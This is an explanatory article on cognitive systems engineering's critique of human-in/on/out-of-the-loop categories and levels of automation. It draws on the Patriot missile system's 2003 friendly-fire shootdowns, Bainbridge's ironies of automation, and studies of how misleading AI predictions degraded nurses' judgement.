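# Cognitive systems engineering's critique of human-in-the-loop categories and levels of autonomy

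## Loops, levels and the field that questions them

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of work that people and machines do together, treating them as a single system. The field began in the early 1980s with power plant control rooms and airliner cockpits, and some of its researchers have since turned to robots, drones and missile systems. Weapons policy has two common ways of describing a partly automated weapon. One is to sort weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The other is to place them on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Both describe how much the machine does and how much is left to a person. Cognitive systems engineers argue that this is the wrong thing to describe, because people and machines succeed or fail together, and how they divide the work is not enough to predict how well they will perform.

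### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is an idea from control engineering. An operator reads a display, works out what the reading means, decides what to do and moves a control. The control changes the machine or its surroundings, and the change appears on the display. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air-defence command, call such a system closed because one can start at any point and follow the steps back to it.

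Weapons policy also uses the idea of a loop to describe how much control a person has over a weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement (an attack on a particular target). With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop attacks once the weapon is running.

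A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 seems to belong in the last category. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station and onboard software then picked the target within it, probably the propane tanks. The strike killed three civilians. The article cautions that the three labels are not universally agreed legal classes, and that the degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can intervene before it attacks.

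Officials do not all mean the same thing by the labels either. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an April revision of US targeting doctrine, the procedure the armed forces use to decide what to fire at. In the new text, "human in the loop" means that a human initiates actions. The text also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to the on-the-loop arrangement, though it does not use that term. "In the loop" is also used for approving an action that a machine proposes, which is a different job from initiating one. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

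The US Department of Defense also defines three classes of weapon that closely track the loop categories, in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued on 21 November 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. This class includes homing missiles, even those that lock on after launch, as long as a person chose the target. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", in the definition that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the following week. A human-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

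A weapon under human supervision is therefore still autonomous in the department's vocabulary. Other writers use the word more narrowly. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account of more than 35 years' work on one air-defence system, reserves "autonomy" for systems that run without human guidance or any chance to intervene. It calls a loosely supervised system "near-autonomous".

A weapon's class matters because some autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials before the department develops or fields them. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, described confusion inside the department over the scope and purpose of that review, which some leaders took for a barrier to building autonomous systems at all. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, largely to make it clearer. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, called it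 "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. The new version kept the three classes but changed "human operator" to "operator" and "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), written for the department, notes that commanders and operators must still use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

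That wording may already be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to ask the secretary what would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for amending the definitions instead of starting again. It is unclear whether the department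 has since issued the new text, so the classes given here are those of 2023.

### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the scale of levels in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. A person at the surface could not steer every movement of such a vehicle over a slow link, so an onboard computer had to do some of the work.

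In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Hawley treats "on-the-loop control" as another term for this role. The supervisor does not operate the machine directly and sees its state only on a computer display.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten steps, which Sheridan reworded in later work. In the version that Hawley and colleagues adapt from his 1992 book, the computer offers no assistance at step 1. At step 4 it suggests one action. At step 5 it carries out that suggestion if the operator approves, and at step 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports after acting. At step 10 it acts and ignores the operator.

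A single level of automation suits a machine that does one thing, but it works less well when designers automate one part of a task and leave another to a person. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages of information processing, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. A radar that finds and labels aircraft by itself but leaves the choice of target to its crew would have a high level for acquisition and analysis and a low one for decision. Researchers still dispute whether such scales help designers or mislead them.

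### Patriot and its two modes

Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, is a concrete example for both schemes. The Army fielded it in January 1984, and it now defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and tactical ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, missile launchers and an engagement control station, where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these stations, and an Air Force authority above it grants permission to engage.

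Hawley sets out the steps from a radar contact to a launch. The radar detects an object and classifies it. The crew adds outside information and context to settle what the object is and whose it is. The crew must then judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement make it a valid target. The modes differ in how the decision to fire is made. In semi-automatic mode the system waits for the operator to authorise the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it, so an operator who does nothing allows the shot. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

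An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s against nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the battle. Hawley calls Patriot's version "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", because operators have few points at which they can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

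The Army at first told units not to use the Patriot missile system's automatic mode. But engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army kept relying on the mode up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, during which Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft.

Hawley and colleagues describe the change of mode using Sheridan's distinction between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer share control when each handles a different part of the system at the same time, and they trade control when one hands it to the other. An operator who switches to automatic mode for an incoming ballistic missile trades control to the computer.

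Loop categories and levels both fit the two modes neatly:

| Loop category | Department of Defense class | Step on the ten-level scale | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | 5: acts if the operator approves | Semi-automatic mode |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | 6: acts unless the operator vetoes in time | Automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | 7 to 10 | Neither mode |

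In the four-stage model, the two modes differ mainly at the decision stage, because the radar detects and classifies objects in both. One switch moves the system from the first row of the table to the second with the same radar, missiles and crew, and anyone who knows the switch's position can tell which class the system is in.

### Where cognitive systems engineering comes from

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A lamp in the control room went out when the control system sent the command to close the valve. The operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve was shut, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak. They misjudged the valve's position because the lamp showed only whether the command had been sent. Listing the broken valve and the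 crew's mistake as separate causes would leave out this link between them.

Computers were then taking over much of the routine handling in control rooms and cockpits, leaving people to supervise. Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews for NASA in the 1980s, found pilots of the new computerised airliners asking what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The older methods of ergonomics worked well for judging whether a dial was legible or a lever was within reach, but they were less useful for questions like these.

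In their 1983 paper, *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles*, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed a different approach. They argued that existing studies treated people and machines separately and worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. They wanted to study cognitive functions and to treat person and machine together as one cognitive system, which uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and adjust what it does. An operator works with a mental model of the machine, and the machine embodies its designers' picture of the operator. Part of the designer's job is to make that picture match real operators. The combination became known by the title of their 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems*. A joint cognitive system is the people, machines and procedures that together pursue a goal and keep a situation under control.

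In the critique that grew out of this work, loops and levels both describe what a machine may do without permission, while the outcome depends on the whole joint cognitive system. Handing a task to a machine changes the work that remains for people, and the belief that it does not is called the substitution myth. Many machines have modes, settings that change how they respond to the same command, and a crew that mistakes the mode can fire a weapon it means to hold. A machine can also fail suddenly in situations its designers did not foresee, and neither scheme records the limits beyond which this happens. People who depend on a machine have to coordinate with it, so they need to see what it is doing, foresee what it will do and redirect it in time. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and colleagues, added objections to levels in particular.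 A single scale conflates a machine's ability to cope without help with its freedom to act without outside control, and a mission involves many functions at once, each with its own division of work. The paper drew on the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which had recommended that the department abandon its debate over definitions of levels. It treats autonomy as an idealised description of how a machine, its work and its situation interact, rather than as a component that engineers can install in a weapon.

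## Why operator and machine are analysed as one system

A Patriot crew needs radar to detect an aircraft tens of kilometres away, but the radar signal does not show that a friendly squadron took off late and is returning by an unusual route. To identify the aircraft correctly, the battery needs both the radar's detection and the crew's knowledge of such circumstances. *Work with technology: some fundamental issues* (1995), the opening chapter of a collection edited by Jean-Michel Hoc, Pietro Carlo Cacciabue and Hollnagel, describes a joint system as one in which operators and machines depend on each other in this way.

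Cognitive systems engineers analyse crew and machine together because people want a weapon to hit the right targets and spare the rest, and whether it does depends on both. Automating part of the work changes what the crew has to do and what crew and machine need from each other. So an engineer who knows only facts about the machine, such as its error rate or how much it may do without permission, cannot predict how well the whole system will perform.

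Machines still need to be studied, since a battery with a poor radar will do badly with any crew. The argument is only that facts about the machine are not enough, and it rests on the claim that automation changes what people do. If the machine had no effect on how a crew judged aircraft, engineers could test crew and machine separately and calculate their combined performance from the results.

Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, explains why researchers who follow Woods study people, tools and situations together. Woods describes cognitive work as an interplay between agents, the artefacts they use and the demands of the outside world. For example, a display that makes one kind of fault obvious may hide another, and how much that matters depends on what the person reading it already knows. Studying each part separately would miss such links. These researchers therefore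 watch qualified practitioners deal with realistic problems, using tools like those they use on the job.

A case from military transport planning shows how a machine can depend on its operator. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), an article in *Ergonomics*, describes work by Emilie Roth and colleagues on software that proposed schedules. The proposals were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When planners could adjust the settings behind the proposals and add their own options, they considered a wider range of schedules than they might have found alone. A test of the software alone could have shown that each schedule was correct for its input data, but the schedules would still have been of little use.

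### The substitution myth

Function allocation is the division of a system's functions between people and machines. Engineers have often done this by asking which of them does each task better. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up a list for this purpose, and the approach became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer using such a list might have software watch the sky all night and leave a person to judge an ambiguous radar contact.

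The method rests on the substitution myth because it assumes that the work left for people stays the same. Bradshaw and colleagues trace their account of the myth to *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002). In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that counting who does what cannot work because automation has qualitative effects, transforming how people do the job and forcing them to adapt their skills and routines.

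One source of new work is supervision. When a machine takes over a task, someone has to check that it does the task properly, which nobody had to do before. The models that systems engineers use let a designer replace a person with a machine without accounting for this work, so *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* proposes a template for adding it to them.

Suppose an operator used to identify aircraft by comparing their speed, height, route and radio replies. Software now does the comparison and puts a label on the screen. The operator's task is now to decide whether to believe the label, which takes knowledge the old task did not require, such as what data the software uses and when it tends to go wrong. The operator may also see less of the raw information. The software now depends on the operator to notice its mistakes.

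Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce a table from a 1997 handbook chapter that compares the expected benefits of automation with what happened in practice. Designers expected machines to relieve people of work, but the machines created new kinds of mental work, often at the wrong times. Designers also expected operators to need less knowledge, but operators needed different knowledge instead. The expected fall in human error came with new failures in coordination between people and machines.

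Savings in effort also tend to disappear, because an organisation that gains spare capacity soon uses it to work faster or take on more. Woods and Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems. If automatic labels halved the time needed to identify an aircraft, a commander might give the same crew twice as much airspace to watch. Bradshaw and colleagues criticise a US Navy programme based on the belief that more autonomous machines would allow smaller crews on large ships. They think more autonomy requires different human expertise and does not always reduce the number of people needed.

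The table summarises patterns that researchers saw across several fields. It does not show how large or how frequent these effects are, and they are surely weaker in some places than in others. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement makes sense for some jobs in industrial manufacturing. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* also accepts that the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines still matter to a designer. It objects to a fixed list because, in a complex setting, whether a person or a machine is better at a task can change with local circumstances that nobody can predict when the system is designed.

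### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that discussions of machines conflate two everyday meanings of "autonomous". A person who can live without help is autonomous in the sense they call self-sufficiency, which for a machine means what it can do unaided. A region free from outside control is autonomous in the sense they call self-directedness, which for a machine means what people allow it to do.

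A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two on a chart and name the problem that arises in each corner:

| | People allow it to do little | People allow it to do a lot |
|---|---|---|
| It can do little unaided | Burden: people carry most of the work | Over-trust: it acts in situations that it cannot handle |
| It can do a lot unaided | Under-reliance: its abilities go unused | Poor understanding: people cannot follow what it is doing |

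Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do, but a failure would have been very costly, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. It is not clear that NASA relied on the rovers too little, because that depends on how well they would have coped on their own, and nobody could fully test that before sending them to Mars.

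Over-trust is the greater worry with weapons. Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode immediately makes it more self-directed, because it no longer waits for authorisation, but does not make it better at telling hostile aircraft from friendly ones. If that ability was barely good enough when an operator checked each engagement, it may not be good enough without those checks.

A machine's self-sufficiency also depends on the situation, so it can change even when the machine does not. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household thermostat, which works without help in a house but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A weapon that performs well over an empty desert might perform badly the next day under a busy air corridor, with the same software and the same permissions. They conclude that designers and users have to keep adjusting the balance between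 the two qualities. They would like machines to gain both together, though the bottom right corner of the chart shows that a capable machine with a lot of freedom still causes trouble if its partners cannot understand it.

A loop category describes how far a weapon directs itself, but not whether it can handle the situation it is in. That depends on the weapon's abilities, the conditions in which a force is using it, and how well its crew can make up for the weapon's mistakes.

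### A worked example of dependent errors

These invented figures illustrate how much the crew's part can matter. An identification system mislabels 5% of tracks, which are radar contacts that the system follows over time. An operator working alone, without seeing the labels, would correctly identify 90% of the tracks that the system mislabels.

Out of 1,000 tracks, the machine mislabels 50. If seeing the label had no effect on the operator's judgement, the operator would catch 45 of these errors and miss five. The share of tracks on which an error gets through would be

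0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Now suppose that the operator sees each label, has only a few seconds to decide and accepts 80% of the machine's errors. Forty errors get through:

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%.

That is eight times as many errors with the same machine and operator. A person approves every engagement in both cases, so both are classed as "human-in-the-loop". Both are also at the same step of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

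If *m* is the share of tracks that the machine mislabels and *a* is the share of those errors that the operator accepts, the operator accepts a wrong label on *m* × *a* of all tracks. Engineers can measure *m* by testing the machine alone, but testing the operator alone gives *a* only if the operator makes the same judgements with and without the machine. In the example, *a* is 10% when the label doesn't influence the operator and 80% when it does.

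A more accurate machine may not solve the problem. If a new version mislabelled only 2% of tracks and operators still accepted 80% of its errors, they would accept a wrong label on 1.6% of tracks. That is less than 4%, but more than three times the 0.5% expected from the less accurate machine with an operator whom the labels did not influence. With operators accepting 80% of errors, the machine's own error rate would have to fall to 0.625% to reach 0.5% overall. Improving the machine could even make the overall result worse if its good record led operators to check it much less.

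The sum so far leaves out the opposite mistake, in which the operator overrules a correct label. If *b* is the share of correct labels that the operator overrules, the total error rate is

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

Even a *b* of 1% would add almost one percentage point to the total, because the machine labels far more tracks correctly than incorrectly. Telling operators to be more suspicious might lower *a* but raise *b*. Which change matters more depends on whether the resulting mistake is firing at a friendly aircraft or letting a hostile one through, and the loop category doesn't show which mistake would result or which change matters more.

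### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods, who work on cognitive systems engineering at Ohio State University, tested how much a machine's mistakes can affect a person's judgement. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and summarised it for a wider audience a month later in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). The figures here come from the summary.

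The participants were 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. A good performance meant high concern for patients who turned out to have an emergency and low concern for the others. The study used four versions of an early-warning tool:

- The nurse saw the case without any AI assistance.
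- An AI system predicted, as a percentage, how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.
- The AI system marked the data most relevant to the patient's condition on a readout of vital signs.
- The nurse saw both the prediction and the marked data.

Nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the marked data to the prediction made no significant difference. The marked data alone had smaller effects in the same directions.

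A drop of more than 100% is possible if the score reflects how well a nurse's ratings separate emergencies from other cases, because misleading predictions can reverse the ratings. Morey and colleagues report that nurses who saw these predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

Nurses handled many of these cases easily by themselves. The algorithm had trouble with some of them, so testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that each could make up for the other's errors. Together they did not, because the nurses' judgement moved towards the algorithm's prediction. In the worked example, the operator likewise accepted the machine's wrong labels, although the operator could have identified most of those tracks alone.

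The nurses made the final judgement in all four conditions, and the AI system could take no action towards a patient, so the loop category would have been "in the loop" throughout. Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. Morey and colleagues think the predictions changed how the nurses thought about the patients, rather than that the nurses were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the machine.

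The study has limits as evidence about weapon crews. Nearly all the participants were students. Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake, but the study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to settle that. Participants read records of past cases and could not examine a patient or wait to see what happened. An air-defence crew has different training and often much less time. The study does show that how well a person does a task alone can be a poor guide to how well they will catch a machine's mistakes.

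Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar harm in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation, whereas good predictions had helped the nurses considerably. The assistance took different forms in the two studies, which may explain the difference.

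Averages can hide the harm from misleading predictions. Suppose nine predictions in ten were very good and one in ten was very misleading. Using the middle of each range in the nurse study, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, the average would still be a gain of about 43%. A hospital that looked only at the average could miss that its nurses were now misjudging patients they used to judge correctly. The 43% is only a rough illustration, since real predictions would mostly fall between these extremes.

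In Joint Activity Testing, Morey and colleagues test people and AI together on difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and they look at each kind of case separately. They warn against only fixing the failures that a test uncovers, since every test will miss some and a fix can introduce new ones. They prefer evaluations that focus on helping professionals notice and recover from unexpected failures. They have some interest in promoting the method because they developed it, but they admit that it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and requires a lot of expertise.

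Asking users whether a tool helps is easier, but it can give the wrong answer. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how the AI tools of the time affected software developers' speed. The developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

### Where a joint system ends

A critic could object that a joint system has no natural boundary. An operator and a console form a joint system, but instructors trained the operator, a company wrote the software and a headquarters set the rules of engagement. If all of them belong to the system, attributing performance to it explains very little.

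*Work with technology* calls the choice of where to draw the system's boundary "entirely pragmatic". The purpose of the investigation determines how much to include. Sometimes the control room is enough, but investigators often have to include management, training, safety policies and software design as well. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* uses an ambulance service as an example. Someone improving a single dispatcher's screen might study only the dispatcher and the screen. Finding out why ambulances arrive late would also involve studying the other dispatchers, who cover different areas, and the drivers, who see things on the road that nobody in the control centre can see.

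That answer is reasonable for a researcher, who can widen the boundary when the evidence points outside it. It is less satisfying for an inquiry into a wrongful shooting, because the choice of boundary may largely decide the finding. Investigators who look only at the console will probably find that the operator pressed the wrong button or failed to press the right one, but if they include training and software, they may find that somebody made the important mistake years earlier. They can partly address this problem by stating where they drew the boundary and checking whether a wider one would change their conclusions.

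People who use the loop categories also have to choose a system boundary. They usually draw it around one weapon and the person who approves or supervises its attacks, and they seldom defend that choice.

### Who decided

Another worry is that analysing operator and machine as one system makes it hard to say who decided anything. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship and found that ten people took part in working out its position and course. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* summarises his findings as showing that none of the ten could be said to have individually determined the ship's progress. After an attack on the wrong target, everyone involved could use the same reasoning as an excuse.

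Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, reports a related concern among some researchers, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that describing AI as a team member could lead developers to build systems people cannot control. Xu answers that people must keep the leading role and the final authority to decide. This protects the principle of human control but does little by itself to improve performance. The nurses in the Ohio State study had final authority, and misleading predictions still led them to misjudge patients.

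According to Bradshaw and colleagues, only people can be held responsible for the consequences of a machine's actions, and only people decide how much authority to give it. Studying the performance of people and machines as one system does not change this. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* notes that people and machines can be viewed jointly even though they are physically separate. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of Hollnagel and Woods's books on the subject, Bade (2008) adds that, for them, the purpose of a joint system is in practice often that of its human part. An investigator can therefore explain a wrong identification by looking at crew and machine together, and still ask which people should be held responsible for it.

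Their answer rules out blaming the machine but leaves open which person is responsible. *Work with technology* defines the operator as the person who controls the system and is responsible for its performance. Bradshaw and colleagues also draw attention to the people who delegate authority to machines. For a missile battery, these would include the commander who orders a crew to use automatic mode, and perhaps the officials who approved the mode. In the worked example, the operator accepted forty wrong labels, but other people had chosen the software, the display and the number of seconds allowed for each decision. If those choices had left the operator with no real chance of catching the errors, it would be hard to justify holding the operator responsible for all forty.

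## How automation changes the work of weapon crews

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what happens to people's jobs when engineers try to automate them away. She focused on industrial plants where computers had begun to run the equipment while operators watched. Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can't automate everything, so the operators are left with the tasks the designers found too difficult. Bainbridge called this an irony because the result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. Missile crews were later left with the same kind of job.

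### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge divided the work that automation leaves to the operator into two tasks. The operator has to check that the automation is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone who can.

Operators need skill to take over from automation. Bainbridge cites studies that compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process to a new setting. Experienced operators got it there smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the new setting. Physical skills fade without practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a beginner. If the readings start to swing after such an operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large.

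Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Some who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job also takes more skill than on an ordinary day.

An operator monitoring a computer can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer is there to make certain decisions faster than a person and take more information into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to judge the results either, and Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task".

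The obvious remedies she considers have problems too. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but they can fail. A simulator can reproduce only the faults that someone has thought of. Written procedures can't cover every case, so managers who train operators to follow instructions still depend on their intelligence to handle the rest. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the same idea to human factors engineering as a whole, which relies on training, procedures, design and automation for its solutions.

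Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, because operators who rarely have to step in learn little from normal work.

Her paper is a short argument supported by other people's studies, some of which found benefits from automation. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot improved overall performance in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. The ironies are drawbacks of automation, and its benefits may outweigh them in many jobs.

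### How long people can keep watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed targets. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a simulated display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the participant had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

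Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim goes further than his results, in which people got worse at the task but still caught most of what they had caught at the start. A 10% drop in detection could still be unacceptable in a missile battery.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sponsored a later experiment on a display meant to resemble a highly automated air traffic control radar of the future. Twenty-six men and 26 women each watched it for two hours. The screen always showed 16 targets, and ten times in each half hour the letters and digits for one of them changed in a way the participant had to detect. People took significantly longer to respond as the session went on, and the slowdown was about the same for both sexes.

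Ten signals in half an hour is one every three minutes, whereas a Patriot crew may wait weeks for a real attack. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence branch, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that Hawley quotes.

The laboratory tasks also differ from a Patriot crew's job in that the main danger in the laboratory is missing the signal. In the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, the system had already drawn attention to a track and classified it as an enemy missile, and the crews had only seconds to judge whether the classification was right. Bainbridge's point about operators who lack an up-to-date picture seems closer to their problem than the experiments on attention. The two problems are still connected, because a crew that has stopped following the air traffic closely will have less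 information for judging a doubtful track.

### Patriot between 1984 and 2003

Hawley writes that Patriot's developers included the automatic mode partly because it was already available from Safeguard, and partly because a mostly automatic air defence might be useful in some Cold War situations. But Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when its users would have accepted very high risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are more kinds of aircraft and more chances to misidentify one.

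Some people in the Army nevertheless wanted Patriot to normally run in automatic mode. Hawley worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s. Their early results suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's 1984 guidance against using the mode was consistent with those results.

The 1991 Gulf War made the Army confident in Patriot and in automatic operation, though analysts still dispute how many Iraqi Scuds the system hit. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In the years that followed, according to Hawley, the Army used less experienced operating crews and gave them less training.

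In 1992 Hawley was working with the air-defence school at Fort Bliss, Texas, and thought the Army was heading for trouble. He urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, without success. He also wrote a paper applying the research on automation to air defence, which went unpublished until his laboratory issued a version in 2005. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that by 2002 Army guidance gave automatic engagement as the default.

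During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, Hawley (2007) puts the fratricide rate at 18%. (Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents, including an attack on a Patriot battery.) The 18% is a share of engagements, and it is very rough because there were only 11. The risk to a friendly pilot flying past a battery was far lower, since thousands of flights came to no harm.

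A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This is Hawley's account of his own warning, and readers can't compare the original paper with the version he published after the shootdowns. He makes a more modest claim about human factors specialists in general, who he thinks can predict well what kinds of error a system will produce but are very poor at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be.

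### What the Army Research Laboratory found

In 2004 General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, how the Army had got into this position. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the records of the official inquiries, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

The team traced the shootdowns to what it called "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without enough thought for the people who will use them. Hawley writes that during Patriot's design and testing, little explicit work went into finding out which tasks would be left to operators, whether people could do them, how to train operators, or how reliable crew and machine would be together. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but everyone assumed, without testing this, that operators would make up for the errors.

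The Army then made the problem worse. It didn't update training or procedures to reflect the classification errors, and crews learned to trust the system without question. They became good at the fixed drills they practised, which convinced them and their commanders that the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The team therefore didn't place most of the blame on the operators, who had largely done what the Army taught them.

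This account is plausible, but the team already knew how the two incidents had ended when it studied them. Its method couldn't show which cause mattered most or whether a better-trained crew would have held fire. A later operational test of software written to fix many of the problems from Iraq gave the Army one partial check. The test unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard of performance, and even with the new software, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still common. A decade later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

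Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, from 1 (least) to 8 (most). An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias, which is accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought, ranked second lowest, with an average of 3.0.

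That is surprising, given how heavily the laboratory blamed over-reliance on the machine. Changes to training after 2003 may have helped, or soldiers may find it hard to notice this bias in themselves. The two problems may also be hard to separate, because an operator who doesn't know how the software classifies tracks has few grounds for disagreeing with it and may simply accept its labels. The specialist warrant officers, who know the system best, were more worried about automation bias than the others, although the groups were too small for a proper comparison.

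### How long it takes to train an operator

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared the time that US Patriot operators needed to qualify with the time for two similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
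| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28 to 40 months |

People who knew the Patriot system estimated that the course for US enlisted operators lasted 19 weeks and that more than half of it dealt with maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for learning to fight an air battle. Israeli operators trained only for the air battle, took regular practical examinations and came off alert duty if they failed one. At the FAA's academy, trainee air traffic controllers had roughly two instructors each for practical work, one to coach them and another to check individual skills.

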